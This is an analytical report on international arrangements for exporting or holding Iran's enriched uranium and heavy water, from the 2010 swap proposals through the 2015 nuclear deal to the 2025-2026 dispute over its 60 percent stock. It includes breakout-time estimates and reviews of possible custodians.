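The five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany agreed on a draft sanctions resolution on 17 May, the same day as the declaration. Iran met its own deadline a week later. Amano (2010) reported in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that Iran had formally accepted the declaration in a letter dated 24 May, and that the IAEA had passed the letter on at once to the three governments. Their replies arrived on 9 June, a few hours before the Security Council voted.

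The Council adopted Resolution 1929 by twelve votes to two, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining. The resolution barred Iran from investing in sensitive nuclear activities abroad and from work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, tightened the limits on its arms imports, and set up cargo inspections. The Council would suspend the measures if Iran suspended enrichment. France said it and its partners would propose a meeting of experts to settle their concerns about the swap, but Iran had already indicated it would not go through with the swap under new sanctions.

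The plans failed much more because of timing than because of the storage terms. The United States had itself offered escrow in Turkey in November 2009 and recommended it again in April 2010. If Iran had accepted in November, it would have shipped most of its stock before it began enriching to 20 percent and before the sanctions were drafted, and the diplomats would have had a few months to negotiate something larger.

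The delay did so much damage because both plans set the amount of uranium Iran would send away but put no limit on the amount it could keep. A limit on the stock at home, which the 2015 nuclear deal later imposed, would have required a bigger shipment in May than in October, and further shipments as long as the centrifuges ran.

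## Iran's uranium shipment to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal

On 28 December 2015 a cargo ship left the Iranian port of Bushehr for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium materials, nearly all that Iran had. Earlier plans, from 2009 and 2010, would have moved only part of Iran's stock, and under the 2010 plan Iran would still have owned the uranium it sent abroad. In 2015 Iran sold the uranium and took natural uranium in exchange. Other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions 19 days after the ship left. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by mid-2020 Iran had rebuilt its stock to nearly eight times the deal's limit.

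### A limit on what stayed in Iran

Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany, along with the European Union's foreign policy chief. Diplomats called Iran's negotiating partners the E3/EU+3.

Under the deal's first annex, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years. During that time it could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched up to that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Iran had to dilute any excess to the level of natural uranium, or sell it abroad and deliver it to the buyer in return for natural uranium. The other governments promised to help arrange the sales contract. Iran could make its uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent into fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, sell it abroad, or dilute it to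 3.67 percent or less.

The 300 kg of gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, about 7.4 kg of that is uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's 25 kg threshold for a possible weapon.

Unlike the earlier plans, the JCPOA limited how much enriched uranium could remain in Iran, so it automatically covered new production. Starting with no stockpile and enriching at its rate of late 2009 and early 2010, about 110 kg of gas a month, Iran would have reached the limit in less than three months. It would then have had to sell or dilute everything else it made. The deal therefore depended on a working export route for as long as Iran wanted something in return for the uranium it enriched.

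The annex also settled the old dispute over fuel for the Tehran reactor. If Iran could not find a commercial supplier, the E3/EU+3 would provide oxide enriched to 19.75 percent in increments of about 5 kg. Iran would get each increment only after the IAEA had verified that it had turned the previous one into fuel or into targets for making medical isotopes. The 2010 plan had promised 120 kg of fuel in exchange for a single deposit, while the smaller increments limited how much the suppliers risked at any one time.

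Iran's equipment mostly stayed in the country. For ten years, Iran could keep enriching uranium at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model. It moved its excess machines to a hall at the same site, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. This arrangement was much closer to the sealing of fuel rods at Yongbyon than to an export. At Arak, where Iran had been building a reactor well suited to making plutonium, it removed the core vessel and filled it with concrete.

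### What Iran sent and what it received

The Barents Observer's *Here comes Iran's low-enriched uranium* follows the voyage of the Belize-flagged ship *Mikhail Dudin* from Bushehr towards St Petersburg. IAEA inspectors helped pack and seal the cargo. In *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal*, AFP quotes a US State Department spokesman who described the cargo as a mixture of uranium enriched to 5 and 20 percent, scrap metal and unfinished fuel plates. Nuclear Engineering International reports remarks to Interfax by a Russian Foreign Ministry source, who mentioned only uranium enriched up to 5 percent. The American description is probably more complete, because the Joint Commission, through which the parties ran the deal, had approved the export of unfinished fuel plates enriched to nearly 20 percent four days before the ship sailed.

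In exchange, Iran received 137 tonnes of natural uranium from Russia and 60 tonnes from Kazakhstan, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Norway paid for the Kazakh uranium. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway assists in the implementation of the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme* (2015) puts the cost at around $6 million, including transport. Norwegian radiation experts checked the Kazakh consignment on its way to Iran on 27 December, the day before the *Mikhail Dudin* left. In 2009 Iran had feared that it would send its uranium away and get nothing in return, but this time at least some of the natural uranium was on its way before Iran's shipment left.

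The Belfer Center notes that Norway's $6 million was more than the market price of the uranium, and asks whether someone also subsidised the Russian part. Air freight may account for some of the difference, but this was clearly not an ordinary commercial sale. In 2015 Russia took the uranium, Kazakhstan supplied part of the replacement, Norway paid for that part, and Azerbaijan helped with the shipment. By contrast, no government had agreed to take the packed fuel rods from Yongbyon or to pay for moving them.

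Iran gave up the enrichment work already done on the uranium it shipped out, but it now had plenty of raw material to do that work again. If the 197 tonnes it received were all yellowcake, a concentrate that is about 85 percent uranium, they contained about 1.2 tonnes of uranium-235. The 11 tonnes it shipped out would have contained less than half of that, even if they were pure uranium enriched to 5 percent.

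### A sale with no right of return

The JCPOA required Iran to sell its excess uranium and deliver it to the buyer. Russia could do as it liked with the uranium after receiving it. Unlike the Tehran Declaration of 2010, the deal gave Iran no right to demand its return.

The US government did not follow the material further. In February 2016 Stephen Mull, the State Department official in charge of carrying out the deal, told Congress that the United States did not know exactly where the uranium was. He called it a Russian custody issue, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. The risk was small because Russia had far more enriched uranium of its own and little use for Iran's. The United States wanted to keep the material out of Iran, and if Russia had sent it back, Iran would have broken the 300 kg limit as soon as it arrived.

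The unfinished fuel plates may have been an exception, closer to a loan than a sale. The JCPOA Joint Commission (2015) approved terms under which Iran would export them for an agreed amount of natural uranium and "repay the value of the natural uranium on a pro-rata basis". Proportional repayment makes most sense if some of the material could later return to Iran as finished fuel.

### Verification, then relief

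The parties tied sanctions relief to a single report. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had taken every required step, including reducing its uranium stock to 300 kg or less through down-blending or "sale and delivery out of Iran". The United States, the European Union and the Security Council lifted their nuclear sanctions the same day.

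At a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing the next month (*Iran Nuclear Deal Oversight*, 2016), Mull estimated that Iran had regained access to slightly more than $100 billion in frozen assets. Debts and stalled trade deals had already tied up about half of that money.

Iran still went first, but it received sanctions relief less than three weeks after shipping its uranium. Under the 2009 proposal, it would have waited about a year for the reactor fuel. A shorter wait leaves less time for a new quarrel or a change of government to spoil the exchange, but it doesn't protect a deal after both sides have done their part, which is when this one ran into trouble.

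### The effect on breakout time

Kerry (2015), in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA*, gave the official American estimates on the day the ship sailed:

| Situation | Time to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| After the shipment alone | More than three times as long, so at least 6 to 9 months |
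| After all the nuclear steps in the deal | At least a year |

The estimate for the shipment is easy to check roughly. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 units from natural uranium, but only about 54 from 3.5 percent uranium. (The first figure assumes that the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, and the second 0.7 percent.) The IAEA's threshold for a bomb is equivalent to about 28 kg of 90 percent uranium. Iran would have needed about 1,500 units to make that much from a large LEU stock, but about 4,400 if it had only the permitted 300 kg and used natural uranium for the rest.

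On these figures, losing the stock nearly triples the work. Iran had also held some uranium enriched to 20 percent, which would have saved it further work, so Kerry's "more than triples" is plausible.

Most of this gain came from the last tonne or two of the cargo. A first bomb takes about 1,300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 percent, and Iran had several times that much. If it had exported only half its stock, it could still have made a first bomb almost as quickly as before, though fewer bombs after that. The low limit on how much Iran could keep therefore mattered more than the amount it shipped.

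Breakout time is the enrichment work required divided by the capacity to do it, so removing centrifuges lengthens it by reducing capacity. According to Mull, Iran dismantled two-thirds of its installed centrifuge capacity. Taken at face value, that would triple the breakout time again, and the two steps together would multiply it by nine, to between 18 and 27 months.

The official figure of one year is much lower. Kerry did not publish a calculation, but two factors probably explain the gap. Many of the centrifuges Iran removed had never enriched uranium, so removing them reduced enrichment capacity by less than the number of machines would imply. Iran could also have reconnected some of the stored machines during a breakout, since they were still at Natanz.

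The shipment and the removal of centrifuges multiplied each other's effect on breakout time, so the added months can't be divided neatly between them. Kerry credited the shipment with the first increase, from 2 or 3 months to at least 6 or 9, but Mull (2015) told the Senate that Iran had already removed more than 5,000 centrifuges by mid-December. Counting the centrifuge removal first would make its share of the increase look larger.

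### Heavy water in Oman

Iran's other exported material, heavy water, stayed Iranian property for a time. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. Reactors that use it can run on natural uranium and are well suited to producing plutonium. The JCPOA put Iran's needs at 130 tonnes until Iran had rebuilt the Arak reactor to a safer design, and 90 tonnes afterwards. For 15 years, Iran would make any excess available for export at international prices.

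But few customers wanted it. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal*, report that the Joint Commission decided privately, in late 2015 or early 2016, to let Iran store its unsold surplus in Oman while it looked for buyers. Their figures, mostly from IAEA reports, show how often Iran needed this:

| Date | Heavy water in Iran | Sent to Oman |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 January 2016 | About 181 tonnes | |
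| Around 16 January 2016 | | 50 tonnes |
| 17 February 2016 | 130.9 tonnes | |
| 24 February 2016 | | 20 tonnes |
| 8 November 2016 | 130.1 tonnes | |
| 19 November 2016 | | 11 tonnes |

Iran sold the first 70 tonnes of heavy water in 2016. The United States bought 32 tonnes for $8.6 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *US Purchases Iranian Heavy Water* (2016). Iran's deputy foreign minister said in May that Iran was proceeding cautiously to make sure the payment would go through, because banks were still slow to handle Iranian money. TASS quoted the head of Russia's state nuclear company as saying that Russia took the other 38 tonnes in September. Diplomats told the Associated Press that Russia paid with about 130 tons of natural uranium, the Iran Times (2017) reported.

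IAEA inspectors sealed the 11-tonne shipment of heavy water in Iran on 12 and 13 November and checked the quantity at its destination on 6 December, according to the agency's report of that day. The heavy water in Oman therefore had an owner, a custodian and a verified quantity. The parties did not publish any agreement on when Oman might return it.

Albright and Stricker argued that Iran was exceeding its limit by storing the excess in a neighbouring country, and that both stocks should count because Iran owned and controlled them. *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, published later by their organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, put the total at 135.2 tonnes, including 11 tonnes abroad.

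The JCPOA supports both readings. One paragraph forbids the "accumulation of heavy water in Iran", which suggests that location is the deciding factor. The annex, however, requires delivery to a buyer, which Oman was not. The United States and its allies accepted the November shipment but stressed that the heavy water still had to reach a foreign customer, as Murphey (2016) reported in *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad*.

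The immediate danger was slight because Iran had no reactor at Arak to put the heavy water in. The criticism about the market is stronger. Iran produced 19.8 tonnes in less than nine months of 2016 and hoped to sell about 20 tonnes a year. The US Department of Energy needed only 6 of the 32 tonnes it bought for the laboratory at Oak Ridge, and it had cancelled a Canadian company's contract to make room for those 6. Albright and Stricker calculated that Iran had sold below both the market price and its own production cost, and American officials told one of the two that another purchase was very unlikely.

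Albright and Stricker wanted Iran to stop producing heavy water or dilute the surplus with ordinary water. Either would have been cheap and safe, but Iran would have lost the sales that made the limit tolerable. A limit with an export clause works only if someone keeps buying the surplus, and here the buyers were two of the governments the limit was meant to reassure.

### How the outlet closed

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and had restored its nuclear-related sanctions by November. The sanctions applied to foreign companies as well as American ones, so anyone who took Iran's surplus uranium risked American penalties. The State Department at first issued 180-day waivers that let other countries continue the nuclear work under the deal.

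On 3 May 2019 the United States ended two of its sanctions waivers for nuclear work with Iran. The State Department's *Advancing the Maximum Pressure Campaign by Restricting Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2019) announced that anyone involved in moving enriched uranium out of Iran in exchange for natural uranium would now face sanctions. The United States would also no longer permit other countries to store Iran's surplus heavy water. It renewed, for only 90 days, the waivers for work at Arak, the existing power reactor at Bushehr and the former enrichment site at Fordow, and for work on fuel for the Tehran reactor.

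The same announcement insisted that Iran be "strictly held to current nuclear limits". The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Moves on JCPOA Nonproliferation Project Waivers* concluded that the United States seemed to be trying to push Iran into a breach without making the remaining parties break their own obligations. The JCPOA obliged those parties to help with projects such as Arak but not to buy Iran's heavy water, and it allowed Iran to down-blend its uranium instead of exporting it.

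Down-blending was feasible, since the IAEA (2016) had verified that Iran down-blended about 12 kg of uranium in the spring of 2016. But Iran would gain nothing from enriching uranium and then diluting all of it again. Supporters of the American decision saw this as an advantage. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, argued that the export waiver had allowed Iran to keep enriching, and described the result of the decision as "a difficult choice" for Iran (FDD 2019). The State Department openly wanted enrichment to stop altogether. Iran could have stayed within its limits after May 2019, but on worse terms than it had accepted in 2015 and with most of the promised economic benefits already gone.

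The decision on heavy water is more worrying for anyone designing an escrow. The State Department said that surplus heavy water stored for Iran "must not be made available to Iran in any fashion". The United States had left the deal and did not own the material, yet it told custodians to withhold a depositor's property. It could do this because a country like Oman has much more to lose from American sanctions than from Iranian displeasure.

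Iran passed its limits in stages:

- **8 May 2019.** A year after the American withdrawal, Iran announced that it would no longer observe the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water.
- **17 June.** A spokesman for its atomic energy organisation said that it had quadrupled its rate of enrichment and would pass 300 kg within ten days, as Baghishov reported for the news agency Trend.
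- **1 July.** Inspectors measured 205.0 kg of enriched uranium against the permitted 202.8 kg, according to the IAEA's report of the same day.
- **8 July.** The IAEA (2019) verified that Iran was enriching above 3.67 percent. Iran's own estimate was about 4.5 percent.
- **17 November.** Inspectors found 131.5 tonnes of heavy water, 1.5 tonnes over the limit, as the IAEA reported the next day.

Iran first exceeded the uranium limit by only about 1 percent. Unlike a country secretly rushing to build a bomb, it gave notice of each step and kept inspectors informed. It was plainly using the breaches to press the remaining parties to help it sell its oil.

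### Uranium for a signature

The main complaint about the exchange is that the two sides gave up different kinds of things. Iran had spent years enriching the uranium and could not get it back once it was in Russia. Sanctions relief was a legal decision that a later president could reverse with a signature, as President Trump did in May 2018.

The negotiators had foreseen that the United States might reimpose sanctions. The American administration promised not to, and Iran stated for the record that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". This gave Iran a right to stop complying but no way to recover the uranium it had shipped to Russia.

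The other side had a much quicker remedy. A government that accused Iran of a serious breach could take its complaint through the Joint Commission in about 35 days and then notify the Security Council. If the Council did not adopt a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 30 days, the old UN sanctions would return unless it decided otherwise. Any permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing the resolution. In 2018 the United States bypassed this procedure and restored its national sanctions.

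In 2016 some American critics feared that sanctions on Iran would be hard to restore. Ed Royce, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that European companies were "sprinting into the Iranian market" and doubted that they would ever turn back if Iran cheated. John Smith, who ran the Treasury's sanctions office, replied that Europe had given up such business before and would do so again. Smith proved closer to the truth about how easily sanctions could return, although they returned because the United States left the deal despite European objections. Royce was right that some relief could not be undone, since Iran kept the assets it had already brought home, as well as its natural uranium.

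Defenders of the exchange reply that Iran's concession was less permanent than it looked. Iran had kept its scientists, 5,060 working centrifuges, thousands more in storage and enough natural uranium to replace everything it had sold. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium* cites IAEA reports that put Iran's enriched uranium at 1,020 kg in March 2020 and 1,571 kg on 5 June. Both figures count only the uranium, and the March figure corresponds to about 1,500 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, slightly more than a first bomb would require. Iran had rebuilt that much within about eight months of passing its limit, and in 2021 it began enriching to far higher levels.

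This reply is persuasive about the first bomb's worth of uranium but weaker about the rest. Iran was adding about 180 kg of uranium a month in spring 2020. If the 2015 cargo was two-thirds uranium by weight, as it would be in gas form, replacing it all at that rate would have taken about three and a half years. Iran also lost further benefits by rebuilding. According to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Ends Sanctions Waivers for Iran Nuclear Projects*, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said in May 2020 that he could no longer justify renewing the waivers for the nuclear projects, citing Iran's expanded nuclear work.

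Iran might have been better protected if Russia had held the uranium in escrow and returned it if sanctions came back, much as Turkey would have done under the 2010 declaration. An American president considering leaving the deal would then have had to expect several bombs' worth of LEU to go back to Iran. But the United States would hardly have accepted such a clause in 2015, and Russia might have refused to honour it in a crisis. Returning the uranium would also have given Iran's enemies a reason to attack before it arrived.

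A deposit from the American side would have been a safer protection for Iran. For example, the United States and its partners could have placed money with a third country, to be paid to Iran if they restored sanctions while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance. The JCPOA included no such fund. It would have needed a custodian able to pay Iran against American wishes, and after the 2019 order on heavy water it is hard to think of one.

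## The dispute over Iran's highly enriched uranium since 2025

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, as the 2015 deal was collapsing. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium when Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 (Murphy 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten bombs. The United States soon joined the bombing. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again, beginning a war that still had no settlement in early December.

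Inspectors have not been able to check the uranium since the first attack. In June 2026 Iran accepted that it would at least dilute the stock, but in November it ruled out sending any of it abroad.

### A stock that inspectors cannot find

By the IAEA's threshold, 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent is enough for a possible weapon. Making 28 kg of 90 percent uranium from Iran's 60 percent stock takes about 62 separative work units if the plant leaves 20 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Making the same amount from the low-enriched uranium Iran exported in 2015 would have taken about 1,500. One group of 174 modern centrifuges, at an assumed 5 units a year each, could do the 62 units of work in under four weeks.

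Iran may have a site where it could enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), dated 13 November, reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had said in March that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels.

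In June 2026 the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* judged that most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was intact but out of reach in underground stores. This is plausible, but no outsider has checked. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. By November they had gone seventeen months without verifying it.

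### Why the missing figure matters

If Iran delivered 350 kg to a custodian and declared that the bombs had destroyed the other 91 kg, inspectors would struggle to test that claim because they last measured the stock before two bombing campaigns. The missing 91 kg would be enough for two weapons.

Some invented figures show how much this can hurt an honest depositor. Suppose the counterparty sees a 30 percent chance that Iran will hold uranium back, and a 40 percent chance that, if Iran is honest, bombing losses will make the delivery fall short. In 100 such cases, 30 deliveries would be short because Iran was cheating and 28 because of real losses. After a short delivery, the counterparty should therefore raise its estimate that Iran was cheating from 30 percent to about 52 percent, even though it had just watched Iran give up enough uranium for eight bombs.

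Collateral works badly for the same reason. If Iran forfeited a deposit whenever the delivery was short, an honest Iran would lose it 40 percent of the time, and cheating would raise that risk by only 60 percentage points. To deter a gain of 100, the deposit would have to exceed about 167, and an honest Iran would lose about 67 on average by taking part.

Inspectors could narrow the gap by watching the excavation, then counting and weighing the cylinders. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moist air and leaves deposits, so they might be able to tell from the rubble whether a cylinder had burst, though probably not how much it had held.

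The process starts with a declaration, and Iran has reason to fear that if it tells the IAEA where the uranium is and the information leaks, its enemies will know where to bomb. Liechtenstein reports that in November Iran refused to discuss monitoring while President Trump was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and pressed the agency to keep what it learned confidential. The IAEA proposed "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

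Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, but so is the Western worry that a government with something to hide would claim the same fear. A ceasefire that covered the excavation would do more than further demands for access to show whether Iran is hiding something, because Iran could no longer cite the threat of attack.

### The options

Negotiators, officials and journalists have raised five ways of handling Iran's uranium:

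| Option | Who put it forward | Who would own the uranium | What Iran would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment to Russia | Russia, repeatedly | Russia after a sale, Iran if Russia only stored it | Natural uranium or reactor fuel after a sale, and American concessions in a wider deal |
| Custody in Kazakhstan | Press reports during the 2026 talks | Not settled | Not settled |
| Removal by the United States | An unnamed US official, June 2026 | Presumably the United States | Peace and sanctions relief |
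| Down-blending in Iran | Iran before the 2026 war, then both governments in June | Iran | Sanctions relief, oil exports and possibly reconstruction money |
| Regional enrichment consortium | Iran and the United States, in different versions, in spring 2025 | The members, for new production | A share of the fuel, and in the American version help with power reactors |

The idea of an enrichment consortium came up in the talks that Oman mediated before the first strikes. Iran wanted Arab partners to invest in enrichment on Iranian soil. According to press reports, the American version would have ended enrichment in Iran once Iran began benefiting from a joint project. The main attraction of a consortium is that foreign partners working inside a plant would make secret enrichment there harder. But it would govern only future production, so the parties would still have needed a separate arrangement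 for the uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 percent.

Down-blending, or diluting the enriched uranium, was on offer before the war. In February 2026 Oman's foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, was mediating again. *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* quotes him telling American television on 27 February that there was agreement to dilute the stock "to the lowest level possible" and turn it into fuel. He presented this as his own view of the talks, and no signed text confirms it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

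Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June. Its eighth paragraph, published in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), says the two countries would agree on a mechanism for dealing with the enriched uranium, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as the minimum. In return, the United States undertook to end all its sanctions and those of the UN, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. American officials described the relief as a waiver, not a permanent end to sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if the waiver covered the negotiating period and a permanent end to sanctions depended on a final deal.

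Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that Iran would be able to export oil again, and that Washington and its allies would discuss a $300 billion reconstruction fund if the parties reached a final agreement. The parties gave themselves 60 days to reach one, but new fighting disrupted the process and the period ended in August without an agreement.

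On 12 June, days before the deal was signed, an unnamed American official told Reuters that the United States would receive the uranium, according to RIA Novosti's *США получат обогащенный уран в рамках сделки с Ираном, утверждает Reuters* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran deal to include handover of enriched material* carried a similar report that day. The signed text did not require a handover. American officials told ABC News (2026) that dilution was the minimum for the coming talks and that they would push for more. Iran International's *US says Iran deal will end enrichment, destroy uranium stocks, cap missiles* (2026) reported that Vice President Vance said on 18 June that under a final deal the stock would be destroyed and all enrichment banned.

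### How much dilution would achieve

The American preference for removal has a technical basis. Andrea Stricker, co-author of the 2016 critique of Iran's heavy-water exports, told Fortune (2026) that down-blending is reversible. She is right, but how easily Iran could reverse it depends heavily on how far it dilutes the uranium and how many centrifuges it keeps.

Diluting Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium from 60 percent enrichment to 3.67 percent would take about 7.4 tonnes of depleted uranium, assuming the depleted uranium contained 0.3 percent uranium-235. Iran would end up with about 7.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than 38 times what the 2015 deal allowed it to keep. Nearly all of the original uranium-235 would still be available, but enriching it again would take much longer. With 174 centrifuges, Iran could make enough material for a bomb in under four weeks from the present stock,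 compared with about 20 months from the diluted stock.

Diluting the highly enriched uranium to the level of natural uranium would undo almost all of the enrichment, but would require some 64 tonnes of depleted uranium. Turning the result into fuel, as Busaidi described, would delay Iran further, because it would have to convert the fuel back into gas before enriching it again. He called that fuel "irreversible", which is too strong for fuel that has never been in a reactor.

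Dilution therefore gives much more protection if Iran has few working centrifuges. The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By October the American demand had shifted toward limiting Iran's enrichment capacity. On 6 October Vance told Reuters that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in that capacity for the war to end. Murphy notes that it was unclear exactly what he meant.

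The Arms Control Association considers dilution inside Iran safe and effective, provided that the IAEA supervises both the excavation and the dilution. This would avoid transporting near-weapons-grade uranium, possibly in damaged cylinders, out of a country at war. But excavation would make the uranium accessible again, and if the talks collapsed before it was diluted, Iran would have usable material. Diluting the contents of each cylinder as it was dug up would keep that risk small.

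### Russia or Kazakhstan as custodian

Days before the first strikes in June 2025, Russia offered to take Iran's surplus uranium and turn it into reactor fuel. On 9 November 2026, its ambassador in Tehran, Alexei Dedov, said the offer to remove the highly enriched uranium still stood, according to RT's *Россия сохранила предложение вывезти высокообогащённый уран из Ирана* (2026).

Russia is clearly qualified to take the uranium. It took Iran's uranium in 2015 and has secure storage. It also supplies the Bushehr power reactor with uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, so it could compensate Iran with fuel. The compensation would be modest, because the whole stock diluted to 4.5 percent would come to about 7 tonnes, perhaps a third of what a reactor that size uses in a year. Iran would be giving up the uranium much more for the political concessions than for the fuel.

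Russia is not neutral, however. It signed a strategic partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025, though the treaty does not oblige it to defend Iran. It is also under heavy American and European sanctions over Ukraine. Washington could fear that Russia would return the uranium to Iran in a crisis. Iran has the opposite worry, that Russia might trade the uranium for something it wants from the United States.

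Kazakhstan looks more independent at first sight. On the day of the June signing, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that the country had been mentioned in recent weeks as a possible third-party custodian. Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and in 1994 it let the United States fly out about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium. It supplied part of the natural uranium Iran received in the 2015 exchange and now hosts the IAEA's fuel bank. Kazakhstan and Iran also both have Caspian coasts, so a ship could carry the uranium across without facing the American naval blockade of Iran's ports, which a cargo from Bushehr would need permission to pass.

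Kazakhstan's position between Russia and the United States is both an advantage and a drawback for a potential custodian of Iran's uranium. It belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and has chosen Russia's state nuclear company to lead the building of its first large nuclear power plant. In November 2025 it also joined the Abraham Accords, the American-sponsored agreements on relations with Israel, which may make it less acceptable to Iran. Kazakhstan exports uranium worldwide, so American sanctions could hurt it badly. The United States ordered Oman and others in 2019 to withhold Iran's heavy water, and it could put similar pressure on Kazakhstan.

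How neutral the custodian has to be depends on the release conditions. In a permanent sale, the United States needs to be confident that the buyer will not send the uranium back, and Iran needs to be paid before or at delivery. Russia could handle such a sale, as it did in 2015. The 2010 proposal for Turkey to hold Iranian uranium gave Iran a right to its return, but covered only low-enriched uranium. No American government is likely to accept the return of uranium enriched to 60 percent to Iran on any terms.

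An escrow would therefore have to return something else, such as reactor fuel made from the diluted uranium. Kazakhstan might be a good place for that, but money for Iran would still need a holder that American sanctions could not easily reach.

### Iran's refusal

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, met President Putin in Moscow on 5 November 2026. Six days later, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that he said Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material and had told Moscow so. He also denied that Iran was in talks with Washington. APA's *Tehran informs Moscow of decision to keep enriched uranium in Iran* (2026) reported that Iran regards the uranium as a national asset.

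Rezaei said that Iran would use the material in building nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Vesti.az's *Иран заявил об отказе передавать обогащенный уран России*. Some navies run reactors on highly enriched uranium, but Iran has no such vessel and would need many years to build one. The claim may be more useful as a legal argument, because standard safeguards agreements let a state arrange with the IAEA to take material out of normal inspection for a military purpose other than weapons. Submarine propulsion is the usual example. Iran could cite the plan as grounds for keeping the uranium in the country and away from inspectors.

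Vesti.az notes that Washington had made Iran's complete surrender of its enriched uranium a main condition for ending the fighting. The day before Rezaei's remarks, Iran's foreign ministry said the matter was not on the agenda for peace talks. Yet the same report cites sources of the broadcaster Al Arabiya as saying that Iran had agreed to a level of 3.67 percent in a possible preliminary deal. Rezaei's refusal blocks shipment to Russia, Kazakhstan or the United States, but it may leave open dilution to that level, because uranium diluted in Iran would not leave the country. The June memorandum did not require export either.

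Iran has good reasons to doubt that handing over the uranium would make it safer. Israel attacked in June 2025 while Iran was negotiating with the United States, and the attack of February 2026 came a day after the mediator had described an Iranian concession. Under the theory of custody, a state can avoid an attack by giving up a source of strength. Suppose an attack would do Iran 100 units of harm, and Iran puts the chance of one at 50 percent if it keeps the uranium. Surrendering the uranium would reduce the expected harm by 30 units if it lowered that chance to 20 percent, but by only 10 if it lowered the chance to 40 percent. If Iran valued keeping the uranium at 20 units, it would give it up only if it believed in the larger reduction, and two attacks during negotiations have made that harder to believe.

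The United States and Israel reply that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon, so keeping the uranium is what invites attack. Murphy points out that the IAEA had found no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. But a stock of 60 percent uranium leaves less time to respond to a weapons programme, and Iran had no power reactor that needed such uranium. Both sides have a point, and they disagree mainly about what would happen after a transfer. A promise not to attack would be worth more to Iran than further sanctions relief, but it is the hardest promise for the United States to back with a deposit.

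Besides its uranium, Iran can bargain with access to the Strait of Hormuz, where it has disrupted shipping since the war began, helping to push up oil prices. RFE/RL reports that in return for reopening the strait, Iran wanted sanctions relief, its frozen funds, an end to the blockade and an end to hostilities across the region, particularly in Lebanon. It makes sense for Iran to trade Hormuz first and keep the uranium for later, because it could close the strait again but could not get exported uranium back.

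American pressure also seemed to be easing. On 9 November Trump called the war "effectively over" militarily, and a day later Secretary of State Rubio said that the economic campaign made major combat unnecessary for now. Analysts saw a softer tone after the Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026). A lower risk of attack might make it safer for Iran to let inspectors in, but it also makes a concession less urgent. Stephen, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, reported on 16 November that Iran was raising the threat of enriching to 90 percent.

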